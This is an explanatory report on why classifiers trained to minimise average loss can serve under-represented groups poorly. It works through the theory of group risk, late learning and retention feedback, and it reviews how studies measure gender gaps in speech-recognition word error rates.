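# Why classifiers trained on average loss do worse on under-represented groups, and what gender studies of speech recognition show

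## What average-loss training is and how group errors are measured

Machine learning means fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, or a "recogniser" for short, turns recorded speech into text. Engineers usually train both by adjusting the model until its average error on the training examples is as small as they can make it. The resulting model can work well overall but badly for people who supply few of the examples.

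Studies disagree about whether speech recognisers do worse on women, although writers on this problem often cite speech recognition as an example, with women as the badly served group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which recognisers do worse on women, studies in which they do better, and studies in which the answer depends on the subgroup. Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers compute a group's error.

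### The training objective

Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gave an early and compact statement of the method. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is on one example. The risk is the expected loss over every case the model could meet. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows the full distribution of cases, so the engineer minimises the average loss over the examples at hand. Vapnik's name for this is empirical risk minimization (ERM):

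$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for the right answer, ℓ for the loss and n for the number of examples. Ordinary least squares and maximum likelihood are both special cases of this description. Vapnik's theory concerns when a low average loss on the training set carries over to new cases. Its bounds apply to the average over the whole population and set no separate limit for any one part of it.

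Now suppose the population consists of K groups. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat the data as a mixture, from which it follows that the overall risk is a weighted sum:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k R_k(\theta)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is group k's share of the data, and $R_k$ is its group risk, the expected loss on examples from that group. A group with a tenth of the data has a tenth of the weight, however large its loss. The worst-case risk is the largest group risk, $\max_k R_k(\theta)$, regardless of the groups' shares. When researchers count mistakes instead of loss, the equivalent is the worst-group error, the highest error rate of any group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) report worst-group accuracy, which is one minus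 this error, alongside average accuracy.

Measuring error by group is useful because models with the same average error can have very different group error rates. If 90% of users get a 5% error rate and the other 10% get 25%, the average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7%. The average is also 7% if both groups have a 7% error rate, or if the large group has no errors and the small group has a 70% error rate.

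Hashimoto and colleagues use the term representation disparity for a low overall risk together with a high worst-case risk "due to a group with small" share. This definition excludes gaps between two groups of equal share and gaps caused by noisier recordings. Their opening example is a recogniser with high overall accuracy but many errors on minority accents, and they also model how such a group might shrink as its members stop using the product. They count Rachel Tatman's 2017 study of YouTube captions among the observed cases, which assumes both that the gap exists and that the group's small share caused it.

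### How a recogniser learns

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe the usual procedure. The training data are recordings paired with transcripts. Software turns each recording into a series of short frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and describes each frame by its energy at different frequencies. One neural network, the encoder, converts the frames into an internal representation. A second, the decoder, produces the text one letter or word fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next letter given the audio X and the letters before it. The loss for a sentence of m letters is

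$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

Each term is zero when the model gives the correct letter a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training reduces the sum of these terms over all sentences in the data, so this is ERM with a particular loss. Another design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), outputs a letter or a blank for every frame and then merges the repeats. Its loss is also the negative log-probability of the correct transcript, summed over the data.

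Some newer systems learn first from audio without transcripts and then from a smaller transcribed set, so a group can be common in one dataset and scarce in the other.

Each step of the decoder is a classification, since it picks from a fixed alphabet. The whole transcript is a sequence with no fixed list of possible values, so a recogniser is a classifier only in a broad sense. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, that the standard fairness criteria for yes-or-no decisions therefore need adapting for transcripts, for instance by counting a transcript as a failure once its errors pass some threshold.

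The loss sums over letters and recordings, so unless the engineers reweight it, a group's share of the objective is its share of the speech, which can be quite different from its share of the speakers.

### Word error rate

People judge a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which does not appear in the loss above. To compute it, software lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one into the other:

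$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{insertions} + \text{deletions}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

Suppose a speaker says "she will meet us at noon" and the recogniser returns "she meet us at the moon".

| Spoken | she | will | meet | us | at | – | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | she | – | meet | us | at | the | moon |
| Error | | deletion | | | | insertion | substitution |

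That makes three errors against six spoken words, a WER of 50%. The rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of words that nobody said. WER also weights all words equally, so a lost "of" counts as much as a lost "Tuesday", as Jurafsky and Martin remark. Before counting, evaluators usually normalise both texts by removing "um" and "uh" and treating variants such as "I'm" and "I am", or British and American spellings, as the same. Without this step, a group that says "um" more often can have a higher WER even if the recogniser is equally accurate on all other words.

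WER changes in whole-word steps, while the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. Engineers can bring the training loss closer to WER, typically in a fine-tuning stage after the main training, according to the survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025). One version it describes mixes the expected number of word errors with the ordinary loss. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025) proposes using the negative of the WER as a reward for the model. Without such a step, training improves a recogniser's WER only indirectly, and two groups with the same average loss can have different WERs.

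### From one sentence to a group

A group's WER can be averaged over recordings or over speakers, and the results can differ. If a test group has two women, one with 90 recordings at 5% WER and the other with 10 recordings at 25%, the group's WER is 7% averaged over recordings and 15% averaged over speakers. Averaging over recordings gives more weight to speakers with more recordings, just as an overall average gives more weight to larger groups. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging within each speaker first and then across speakers, and they note that not all studies do this.

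The same reasoning applies to statistical tests. A hundred recordings of one person are not a hundred independent observations of women's speech. For a gap of size δ between two groups, and a standard deviation σ between speakers, Herron and colleagues put the number of speakers needed in each group at

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where the two z values depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed effect the researcher accepts. With conventional settings, a gap of 10 percentage points and a spread of 15 points between speakers, they arrive at about 35 speakers per group. The requirement grows with the inverse square of the gap, so on the same assumptions a 3-point gap would take nearly 400. Longer recordings of the same people help only up to a point, since the differences between the people remain.

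### Gap or ratio

Researchers can compare groups' WERs by difference or by ratio, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions. WERs of 3% and 6% differ by 3 points, as do WERs of 30% and 33%, but the worse-served group gets twice as many errors per word in the first case and only a tenth more in the second. *InterCorrect* (2026), a study of methods for making recognisers fairer, measures the absolute gap, which is the highest group WER minus the lowest. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, prefer the max/min ratio, which is the highest divided by the lowest, because it does not depend on the overall error level. A ratio of 1 means the groups have equal WERs.

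The ratio becomes unstable as the best group's error nears zero, a weakness that *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes for face verification. For example, WERs of 0.1% and 0.4% give a ratio of 4, though they differ by only three errors per thousand words.

"WER gap" can mean an absolute or a relative difference, and a reader who sees the phrase in an abstract cannot tell which is meant. Herron and colleagues use it for a relative difference. They express each group's WER as a percentage above or below the dataset average, then subtract the lowest figure from the highest. For two groups of equal size, WERs of 3% and 6% give a gap of about 67 by this definition, while WERs of 30% and 33% give a gap of about 10, although both pairs differ by 3 percentage points.

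Which of two real recognisers looks fairer can depend on the measure used. Ginjala and colleagues compared error by ethnicity on Fair-Speech, a set of recordings in which American speakers all read from the same prompts. Of the nine recognisers they tested, Wav2Vec2-large, an older one, had the lowest error ratio between groups. The ratio for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer one, was almost twice as high, but its gap in points was much smaller. Both models did worst on Black speakers, but Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made about a fifth as many errors on them. Ginjala and colleagues call the older model's result "low-accuracy parity" and advise reporting each group's WER along with a relative measure.

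Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a Dutch recogniser on adult native speakers and tested it on children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers talking to a machine. They then retrained it with speeded-up, slowed-down and otherwise altered copies of the training recordings. WER fell for all five test groups, but it fell most for native teenagers, who already had the lowest WER, so both the gap and the ratio grew.

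| Case | Source | Lowest group WER | Highest group WER | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large, by ethnicity | Ginjala and colleagues | about 26% | 41.6% | about 15 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, by ethnicity | Ginjala and colleagues | 2.79% | 8.45% | 5.7 | 3.03 |
| Dutch recogniser, original training | Patel and colleagues | 38.6% | 59.4% | 20.8 | 1.54 |
| Dutch recogniser, altered copies added | Patel and colleagues | 26.4% | 54.4% | 28.0 | 2.06 |

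Whether the retrained Dutch system is less fair depends partly on values, so a formula alone can't determine it. Readers can reasonably expect a study to report the word error rate for every group, so that they can compare the groups however they choose.

The group figures are also needed to show which group does worse. Highest error minus lowest is never negative, and highest over lowest is never below 1, whichever group has the higher error. Ginjala and colleagues report a gender ratio of 2.42 for one recogniser on Fair-Speech, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether women or men had the higher error. In an earlier analysis of the same dataset, discussed by Herron and colleagues, men's WER was twice women's. The men were also far more likely than the women to be African American, so some of that difference probably reflects race or dialect instead of gender.

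### What "under-represented" means for women

In this report, a group is under-represented if it makes up a small share of the training data, whatever its share of the population. Speakers with a minority accent are rare in the population and usually rare in the training data too. Women are about half of all speakers, but they can still be under-represented in the data.

Women's share of the training data varies a lot between corpora. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, found that women were 33.16% of the speakers in their French broadcast training data but had only 22.57% of the speaking time. The second figure is closer to women's weight in the training objective. LibriSpeech, a widely used corpus of English audiobooks, is more balanced. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition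 Technology* (2025) counts 1,128 women and 465 hours of their speech in LibriSpeech's training set, out of roughly 2,500 readers and 1,000 hours in the whole corpus. If a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech does worse on women, a scarcity of women's speech is a poor explanation. For many widely used systems, nobody outside the developer can check women's share of the data. OpenAI, for example, released its Whisper recognisers without their training data.

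Nearly all of these figures use only two gender labels. LibriSpeech labels each reader as female or male and gives no other demographic information. Patel and colleagues note with regret that evaluations typically treat gender as binary. The error rates for speakers who are neither women nor men are therefore mostly unknown.

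## Theory: how an average objective can fail a small group

A small weight in the average hurts a group only when groups share parameters but need different values for them. If a model has separate parameters for every group, then minimising $\sum_k \alpha_k R_k$ minimises each $R_k$ separately, and with enough data a group with 1% of the examples gets as good a fit as a group with 99%. A small group can also do badly because the model has too few of its examples to learn from, or because its labels or inputs are noisier, which can happen whatever its share of the data. These causes can produce the same error rates, but collecting more data should affect each one differently.

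### Shared parameters

The simplest case has one parameter. Hashimoto and colleagues consider two groups, one whose members all have the value +1 and one whose members all have −1, and a model that must predict a single number θ for everybody under squared loss. They begin with equal groups, for which the best fit is 0. Suppose instead that the group at +1 supplies 90% of the data. The average loss is then

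$$0.9\,(\theta-1)^2 + 0.1\,(\theta+1)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.8(θ − 1) + 0.2(θ + 1) = 0, so θ = 0.8.

| Fit | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.8 (ERM) | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| θ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ERM reaches the lowest possible average loss here, 0.36, but the minority's loss is 81 times the majority's. For a minority share α, the fitted θ is 1 − 2α, the majority's loss is 4α² and the minority's is 4(1 − α)². These formulas don't depend on the number of examples, so even a thousand times as much data in the same proportions would not change the minority's loss. Minimizing the worst-off group's loss instead would give θ = 0, because moving θ in either direction from there raises one group's loss above 1.

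Under absolute loss, |θ − z|, the outcome is more extreme. Raising θ by a small amount anywhere between −1 and +1 saves nine times as much on the majority as it costs on the minority, so the best fit goes all the way to +1. The majority's loss is 0, the minority's is 2 and the average is 0.2. A minority of 49% would do no better than one of 10%, but at 51% the fit would jump to −1. (Squared loss leads to the mean of the data and absolute loss to the median.)

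A speech recogniser trained with logarithmic loss can give some probability to a minority's pronunciation and still always transcribe it wrongly. Suppose the same sound stands for one letter in 90% of the training speech and for another in the remaining 10%, and nothing else in the audio distinguishes the two cases. The best fit gives the first letter a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The loss is then about 0.1 for the majority and 2.3 for the minority. If the software outputs the most likely letter, it transcribes the sound the majority's way every time.

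Modern models have millions of parameters, which makes this kind of conflict less likely but doesn't rule it out. *On the Fairness of Multitask Representation Learning* (2023) studies models that use one shared internal representation for many prediction tasks. Most tasks need $r_0$ dimensions, and a minority need a further $r_1$. A representation with only $r_0$ dimensions has a small average risk but explains almost nothing about the minority tasks. With $r_0 + r_1$ dimensions, the shared model does about as well on both groups of tasks as separate models would.

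*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) makes a related comparison for ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. According to the summary by Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) in *When majority rules, minority loses*, a single model fitted to pooled data can have a wider gap between groups than separate models would.

### Too few examples

Training a separate model for each group removes the conflict, but each model has less data to learn from. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports that in preliminary tests, fitting one classifier per group raised the error rates of both groups.

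If individual values have variance σ², the mean of n independent examples has variance σ²/n. The estimate for a group with 1,000 examples therefore has nine times the variance, and three times the standard error, of the estimate for a group with 9,000.

The effect of a small sample depends on how much the model has to estimate. Estimating a single mean from 1,000 examples adds only 0.1% of σ² to the expected squared loss, a negligible amount. Ordinary least squares with p parameters adds roughly pσ²/n, so with 100 parameters the increase is about 10% of σ² for a group with 1,000 examples and about 1% for a group with 10,000. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) proves a version of this for a more elaborate estimator: as the minority's share shrinks towards zero, the variance multiplied by the share tends to a constant. When the share is already small, cutting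 it from 2% to 1% of the sample therefore roughly doubles the variance.

How quickly a classifier's error falls with more examples depends on how well the available rules can fit each group. In the favourable case, described in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026), every group has some permitted rule that makes no errors on it. A group's error then falls roughly as $1/n_k$, where $n_k$ is its number of examples. Without that assumption, the guaranteed rate is slower, about $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, and applies to the error in excess of the best rule's. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) uses the same square-root rate for a rule trained on one group's data. If one group has nine times as many examples as another, their bounds differ ninefold in the first case and threefold in the second. These bounds are upper limits, and a real classifier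 can do much better, so they are a better guide to how error falls with more examples than to the size of any actual gap.

So far each group has learned only from itself. In practice a model can use one group's examples to improve its predictions for another, since most of what a recogniser learns about English from men's speech also applies to women's. Rolf and colleagues proposed a scaling model in 2021 that keeps the two contributions apart:

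$$R_k \approx a_k\, n_k^{-p_k} + b_k\, n^{-q_k} + c_k$$

The first term falls as the number of examples from the group, $n_k$, increases. The second falls as the total number of examples, $n$, increases, whichever group they come from. The constant $c_k$ remains however much data there is. If the first term is large, the group's share of the data matters a great deal. If the second dominates, adding data from almost anyone helps the group.

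One consequence is that proportional sampling is often not the best choice even for the average. Take two groups that make up 90% and 10% of users, with the same $a_k$ and with $p_k = 1$, and hold the total number of examples fixed. If the minority supplies a share s of the training data, the part of the average loss that depends on s is proportional to

$$\frac{0.9}{1-s} + \frac{0.1}{s}$$

The expression is smallest at s = 0.25. Raising the minority's share of the data from a tenth to a quarter lowers it from 2 to 1.6, because the minority's early examples reduce it more than the majority's late ones do.

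However, the model can only predict that adding data from other groups will lower a group's loss or leave it unchanged. It cannot represent the +1/−1 example, where adding majority data moves the fit further from the minority and raises the minority's loss. The parameters are also hard to estimate. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried power-law fits of this kind on image and text data and found that small changes in the data altered the fits substantially, a problem that Rolf and colleagues had also reported. Alloula and colleagues used straight lines instead.

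### Noisier labels and less informative inputs

The right answer is harder to predict for some groups, no matter how many training examples there are. If the most likely answer given the inputs is correct 98% of the time for one group and 90% for another, the best possible classifier has error rates of 2% and 10%.

Chen and colleagues give a way to separate this from the other causes. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training a classifier on each. At a given input, call the majority vote of those classifiers the main prediction, and call the prediction with the lowest possible expected error the optimal prediction. Bias is the loss of the main prediction measured against the optimal one. Variance is the average loss of the individual classifiers measured against the main prediction. Noise is the expected loss of the optimal prediction against the true answers. Averaging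 over a group's inputs gives

$$\text{error}_k = \text{noise}_k + \text{bias}_k + \text{variance}_k$$

and the gap between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

For squared loss, these terms are plain averages. For yes-or-no mistakes, the noise and variance terms have weights that can be negative. Where the main prediction is wrong, a classifier that disagrees with it is right, so variance there reduces the error.

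More examples from the same population reduce variance, but not bias or noise. A model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation, has bias that a more flexible model can reduce. Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, so reducing it requires measuring more of them. They also prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have equal expected errors for both only if it uses new information or has extra bias or variance for at least one group, which makes predictions for that group worse than they need to be.

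Their main example uses the Adult dataset, 32,561 records from a US census survey, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the records are for women. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an error rate 8.5 percentage points higher for men (95% interval roughly 2 to 15), the opposite of what the group shares alone would suggest. By one method, the estimated noise was between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women.

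Among people who actually earned more than $50,000, however, the forest missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut this gap by 40%, as one would expect if part of it came from variance. High-earning women make up only about 3% of the training set in the version of the data that Bachoc and colleagues use. But when Chen and colleagues extrapolated to unlimited data, a gap of about 4 points remained in the share of high earners missed, and one of about 8 points in the share of low earners wrongly classified as high. Among managers and executives, the forest missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain men's salaries better than women's in those jobs, which would make this a problem of uninformative inputs.

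In another of their tasks, predicting book ratings from review text, the squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. They estimate that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could close the gap completely.

Noise can also produce a gap between groups when both have the same amount of it. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows this for linear regression. Measurement error in an input flattens the fitted line (called attenuation), which pulls every prediction towards the overall average. The majority group largely determines that average, so it sits close to it.

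For example, let the true relation be y = z for everyone. Let z have mean 0 in a group with 90% of the data and mean 4 in a group with the other 10%, with variance 1 within each. The recorded input is z plus independent noise of variance 1. The overall mean of z is 0.4 and its overall variance is 2.44, so the fitted slope is 2.44/3.44, or about 0.71, instead of 1. On average, the fitted line overpredicts the majority by 0.12 and underpredicts the minority by 1.05. More data would not remove these average errors, but adding each person's group as an input would, because the model could then fit a separate intercept for each group.

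### When average-loss training does no harm

That remedy works more generally. Suppose the data are unlimited and the model can represent any function of the inputs. Under squared loss, ERM then predicts, at each input x,

$$f(x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\; E[\,y \mid x, k\,]$$

where P(k | x) is the fraction of people with input x who belong to group k. If x reveals the group, one of those fractions is 1 and the others are 0, so the prediction is simply the best one for that group. If the groups have the same expected answer at every x, the fractions cancel out and the prediction is again best for everyone. In the +1/−1 example neither condition holds, since the model has no input at all to tell the groups apart and their answers are opposite. Given a group label, it would fit +1 to one group and −1 to the other, with no loss for either.

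*When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of this kind for any loss on a fixed training set. It compares ERM with minimax training, which minimises the largest group risk. Its first theorem requires the model class to contain a function that identifies each group from the inputs. The class must also contain every combination that applies one of its functions to one group and another to everyone else. Deep decision trees can represent these combinations by splitting on the group first.

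To prove this, suppose ERM's solution were not the best available for some group. Engineers could replace its predictions for that group with better ones and leave the rest unchanged. The combined model would be in the repertoire and have a lower average loss, which contradicts the assumption that ERM had found the lowest. If the inputs identify only a fraction of a group with certainty, the same argument holds for that fraction.

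A separate result covers groups that the inputs do not reveal. Minimax training cannot improve on ERM for any of these groups if the label is independent of the group given the inputs and ERM finds the best prediction at every input.

"Harmless" in this sense still allows unequal error rates. A group with noisier labels has more errors, and the theorem implies only that no other model in the repertoire would do better on that group with the same data.

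Singh and colleagues tested the idea on 36 tabular datasets with five types of model, giving each model the group as an input. On held-out data, they established statistically that ERM's worst-group accuracy was no more than one percentage point below that of minimax training for all five types. The evidence was weaker for simpler models. On the training data, they could not establish the same margin for decision trees limited to two levels of splits, though they could for trees with four or eight. The comparison may also favor ERM in some cases, because the minimax method is not guaranteed to converge for neural networks and sometimes gave them notably poor accuracy.

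The larger limitation is that the theorems concern risk on the training set and don't account for sampling error. An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training example, so it can have almost no training loss in any group. It can still fail on new members of a small group, for instance if it relies on a spurious correlation, a link between an input feature and the label that holds for most training examples but fails for some groups.

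Women and men probably come close to meeting the first condition in speech recognition, since software can usually infer a speaker's gender from the voice. Training a large recogniser on plenty of speech from both should therefore involve little trade-off between them. If a large recogniser does worse on one group, scarce examples or poorer recordings and transcripts are more plausible explanations than a trade-off in the model's parameters. A small recogniser has fewer parameters with which to treat the voices differently.

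### Groups that the model learns late

Everything above concerns the minimum of the average loss. Engineers try to reach it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, but they often stop before they get there. Several papers from 2025 examine what happens to small groups during training.

Bachoc and colleagues split the training loss into a large majority part and a small minority part. They prove that when the minority part is small enough, and under some conditions on the smoothness and curvature of the losses, every minimum of the full loss lies close to a minimum of the majority part alone, which they call a "stereotypical" solution. Almost everywhere in parameter space, a step that lowers the full loss also lowers the majority's loss. Training can therefore look much as if the minority were absent until it nears a stereotypical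 solution, where gradients become small and progress slows.

Their worked example again has one parameter, x. The majority's loss is $x^2/2$ and the minority's is $w(x-c)^2/2$, with a small weight w. The majority's loss is lowest at x = 0, and the full loss is lowest at $x = wc/(1+w)$. With w = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, gradient descent starting at x = −2c takes about 525 steps to reach 0 and about 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to the full loss's minimum.

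That last stretch cuts the minority's loss by only about 2% in this example, because both groups still share one parameter. In a large network, a small change in the parameters can matter much more. Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on two classes of photographs with a minority of about 3%. The majority-only solution and the full solution differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the parameters, but training took 469 passes through the data to get from one to the other.

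They also measured the delay directly, as the extra training the minority needed to reach a given accuracy after the overall accuracy had reached it. For high-earning women in the Adult data, reaching 90% took 416% longer. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they cut one class to 1% of its normal size. The delay in reaching 90% was then 450% for the smallest network in the comparison and 145% for the largest. With the class at 80% of its normal size, there was no delay.

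Most of these figures describe accuracy on the training data, and they depend heavily on the threshold. For that smallest network, the delay was 62% at a threshold of 99%, because overall accuracy itself took longer to reach that level. The minorities also differ from groups such as women or speakers with an accent because they are defined at least partly by the correct answer. One is a class of photographs, and the other consists of women with a particular correct answer, so a classifier that favours the more common answer will fail them.

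Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, derive exact learning speeds for a linear model under squared loss. Each class c has a frequency $p_c$ and its own direction in the input space, at right angles to the others. Under gradient descent with step size η, the weight for class c after t steps is approximately

$$w_c(t) \approx w_c^{*}\left(1 - e^{-\eta\, s_c\, t}\right), \qquad s_c = \mu^2 p_c + \sigma^2$$

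where $w_c^{*}$ is its final value, μ is the length of the class's mean input and σ² is the noise in the inputs. Commoner classes have a larger $s_c$ and so approach their final values faster. With frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other settings that Vasudeva and colleagues use for illustration, the weight for the commonest class gets within 10% of its final value after about 370 steps, and that for the rarest after about 710.

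They compare this with spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of the recent training method Muon, which rescales each update so that all the directions grow at the same rate. Both methods end at the same solution, so in this model the spectral method has an advantage only if training stops early. That advantage comes from the order of learning, since the data and the loss are unchanged. In experiments on unbalanced image data, Muon also did better on the rare classes, particularly early in training.

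*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) extends the question to minorities that nobody has labelled, such as images taken in rare visual conditions. This is closer to the situation of engineers whose recordings have no information about the speaker.

### What a larger share should do

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training examples come from one group. Engineers could double the group's share while keeping the total fixed, or collect ten times as much data in the same proportions. How much each step should help depends on why the classifier does worse on that group.

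| Cause | Share raised from 10% to 20%, total fixed | Ten times the data, same shares |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict over one parameter (the +1/−1 case, squared loss) | Minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 2.56; majority's rises from 0.04 to 0.16 | No change |
| Too few examples, separate parameters | Minority's variance halves; majority's rises by an eighth | Both variances fall to a tenth |
| Noisier labels or less informative inputs, flexible model | No change in the noise | No change in the noise |

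If raising a group's share of the training data lowers its error rate, the result is therefore consistent with both conflict and scarcity. Varying the total amount of training data as well would help distinguish them. Late learning could also explain the result, because a larger share shortens the delay, as would longer training. If the error rate doesn't fall, the cause may be noise, or the model may already have learned what it needed for that group from the other groups' data.

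Alloula and colleagues offer a way to predict that last outcome. They take a pre-trained model, keep its internal representation fixed and retrain only the final layer, on datasets that differ only in the groups' shares. Let ε be the total variation distance between two groups' representations among examples with the same label. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any set of representations, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For two such retrained models, the accuracy on either group can differ by at most

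$$2\varepsilon + |\text{difference in overall accuracy}|$$

If ε is 0.01 and the overall accuracies are equal, no change in the shares can move a group's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Groups with very different representations may or may not respond to a change in share. The limit also rises quickly with ε. On handwritten digits, Alloula and colleagues measured a distance of 0.17 between digits above and below 5, which allows a change of up to 34 points.

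The experiments varied a group's share of the retraining data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, with the total fixed. For some groups, this did not change accuracy. A chest X-ray classifier was equally accurate on older patients whether all or none of the retraining images showed them. A skin-lesion classifier, by contrast, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its retraining data included none of them. Neither a group's earlier scarcity nor its poor initial accuracy reliably predicted whether it would benefit from a larger share. The distance between representations was a much better predictor.

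For two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by imaging procedure or camera view raised mean group accuracy by about 3 points. The models had already learned from large collections of images, so a group that made up 0% of the retraining data had still appeared in their earlier training. When Alloula and colleagues instead trained or retrained whole networks on the smaller datasets, a group's share affected its loss up to ten times as strongly.

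## Theory: how retraining on the remaining users can widen a gap

If a company retrains a speech recogniser on its own users' speech, each group's share of the training data depends on who keeps using it. People who get many errors may give up, which leaves fewer examples of their speech for the next version. That version may make even more errors on similar speakers who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification. Their opening example is a speech recogniser, but their evidence consists of proofs, simulations and an experiment on text autocompletion.

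### The retention model

Time runs in rounds. In each round, engineers fit a model by ERM to data from the current users. Each user then stays or leaves, and the probability of staying falls as the risk of the user's group rises. New users arrive, and the engineers retrain on everyone present. The expected number of users from group k, written $\lambda_k$, therefore changes from round t to the next as follows:

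$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

Here ν is the retention function, which gives the fraction of users who stay at a given level of risk, and $b_k$ is the number of new users each round, a constant that does not depend on how well the model works.

Unequal retention changes the groups' shares even if nobody retrains the model. Suppose two groups gain the same number of new users each round, but one keeps 90% of its users each round and the other keeps 80%. The first group settles at ten rounds' worth of new users and the second at five, so the second ends up as a third of all users. Retraining adds feedback, because the new shares change each group's loss, which in turn changes its retention.

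### An equal split that doesn't last

Hashimoto and colleagues apply the model to the earlier example of two groups at +1 and −1 under squared loss, with retention $\nu(x) = e^{-x}$. When the groups are equal, the fit is 0, both have a loss of 1 and 37% of each group stay. With equal arrivals too, the next round looks the same as the last, so the equal split is a fixed point. Away from it, retention diverges quickly:

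| Smaller group's share | Larger group's loss | Smaller group's loss | Larger group: fraction staying | Smaller group: fraction staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 1.44 | 53% | 24% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 78% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.04 | 3.24 | 96% | 4% |

Equal arrivals pull the groups back towards equality, while unequal retention pushes them apart. To see which effect wins, suppose chance makes one group larger than its equal-split size by a small fraction d and the other smaller by d. The fit moves to d, so the losses become about 1 − 2d and 1 + 2d, and the fractions who stay become about (1 + 2d)/e and (1 − 2d)/e. The number staying from the larger group is then proportional to (1 + d)(1 + 2d)/e, or roughly (1 + 3d)/e. Once the new users have arrived, the imbalance is

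$$d_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{3}{e}\,d \approx 1.10\,d$$

At that rate, a group with 51% of the users would have 60% after about 23 rounds. If the two groups had the same retention rate, the factor would be 1/e, about 0.37, and the imbalance would soon disappear.

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove a general condition for K groups that start with equal sizes and equal risks, under a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere). The equal split is unstable if

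$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L^{\top}\big) > \frac{K\,(1-\nu)}{-\nu'}$$

On the left, ∇L contains the gradient of each group's risk, H is the curvature of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The left side measures how strongly a small shift in the shares changes the groups' losses. On the right, 1 − ν is the fraction of users who leave each round, and −ν′ is how steeply retention falls as loss rises. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2(e − 1), about 3.4, so the equal split is unstable.

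Whether the equal split is stable depends on how much of the turnover is due to errors. If a tenth of users leave each round in the two-group example, the equal split is unstable only if each extra unit of loss cuts retention by more than 5 percentage points. A product could therefore keep the groups equal if its users mostly come and go for other reasons. Under absolute loss, however, no retention function can stabilise the equal split, because the model fits the larger group entirely, however small its majority.

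Once the imbalance is established, the smaller group's share of users tends to zero because its size levels off while the larger group keeps growing. If 1,000 new users joined each group every round, the smaller group would level off at about 1,020 users, nearly all of them new. The larger group would lose almost nobody and would eventually grow by nearly 1,000 users a round.

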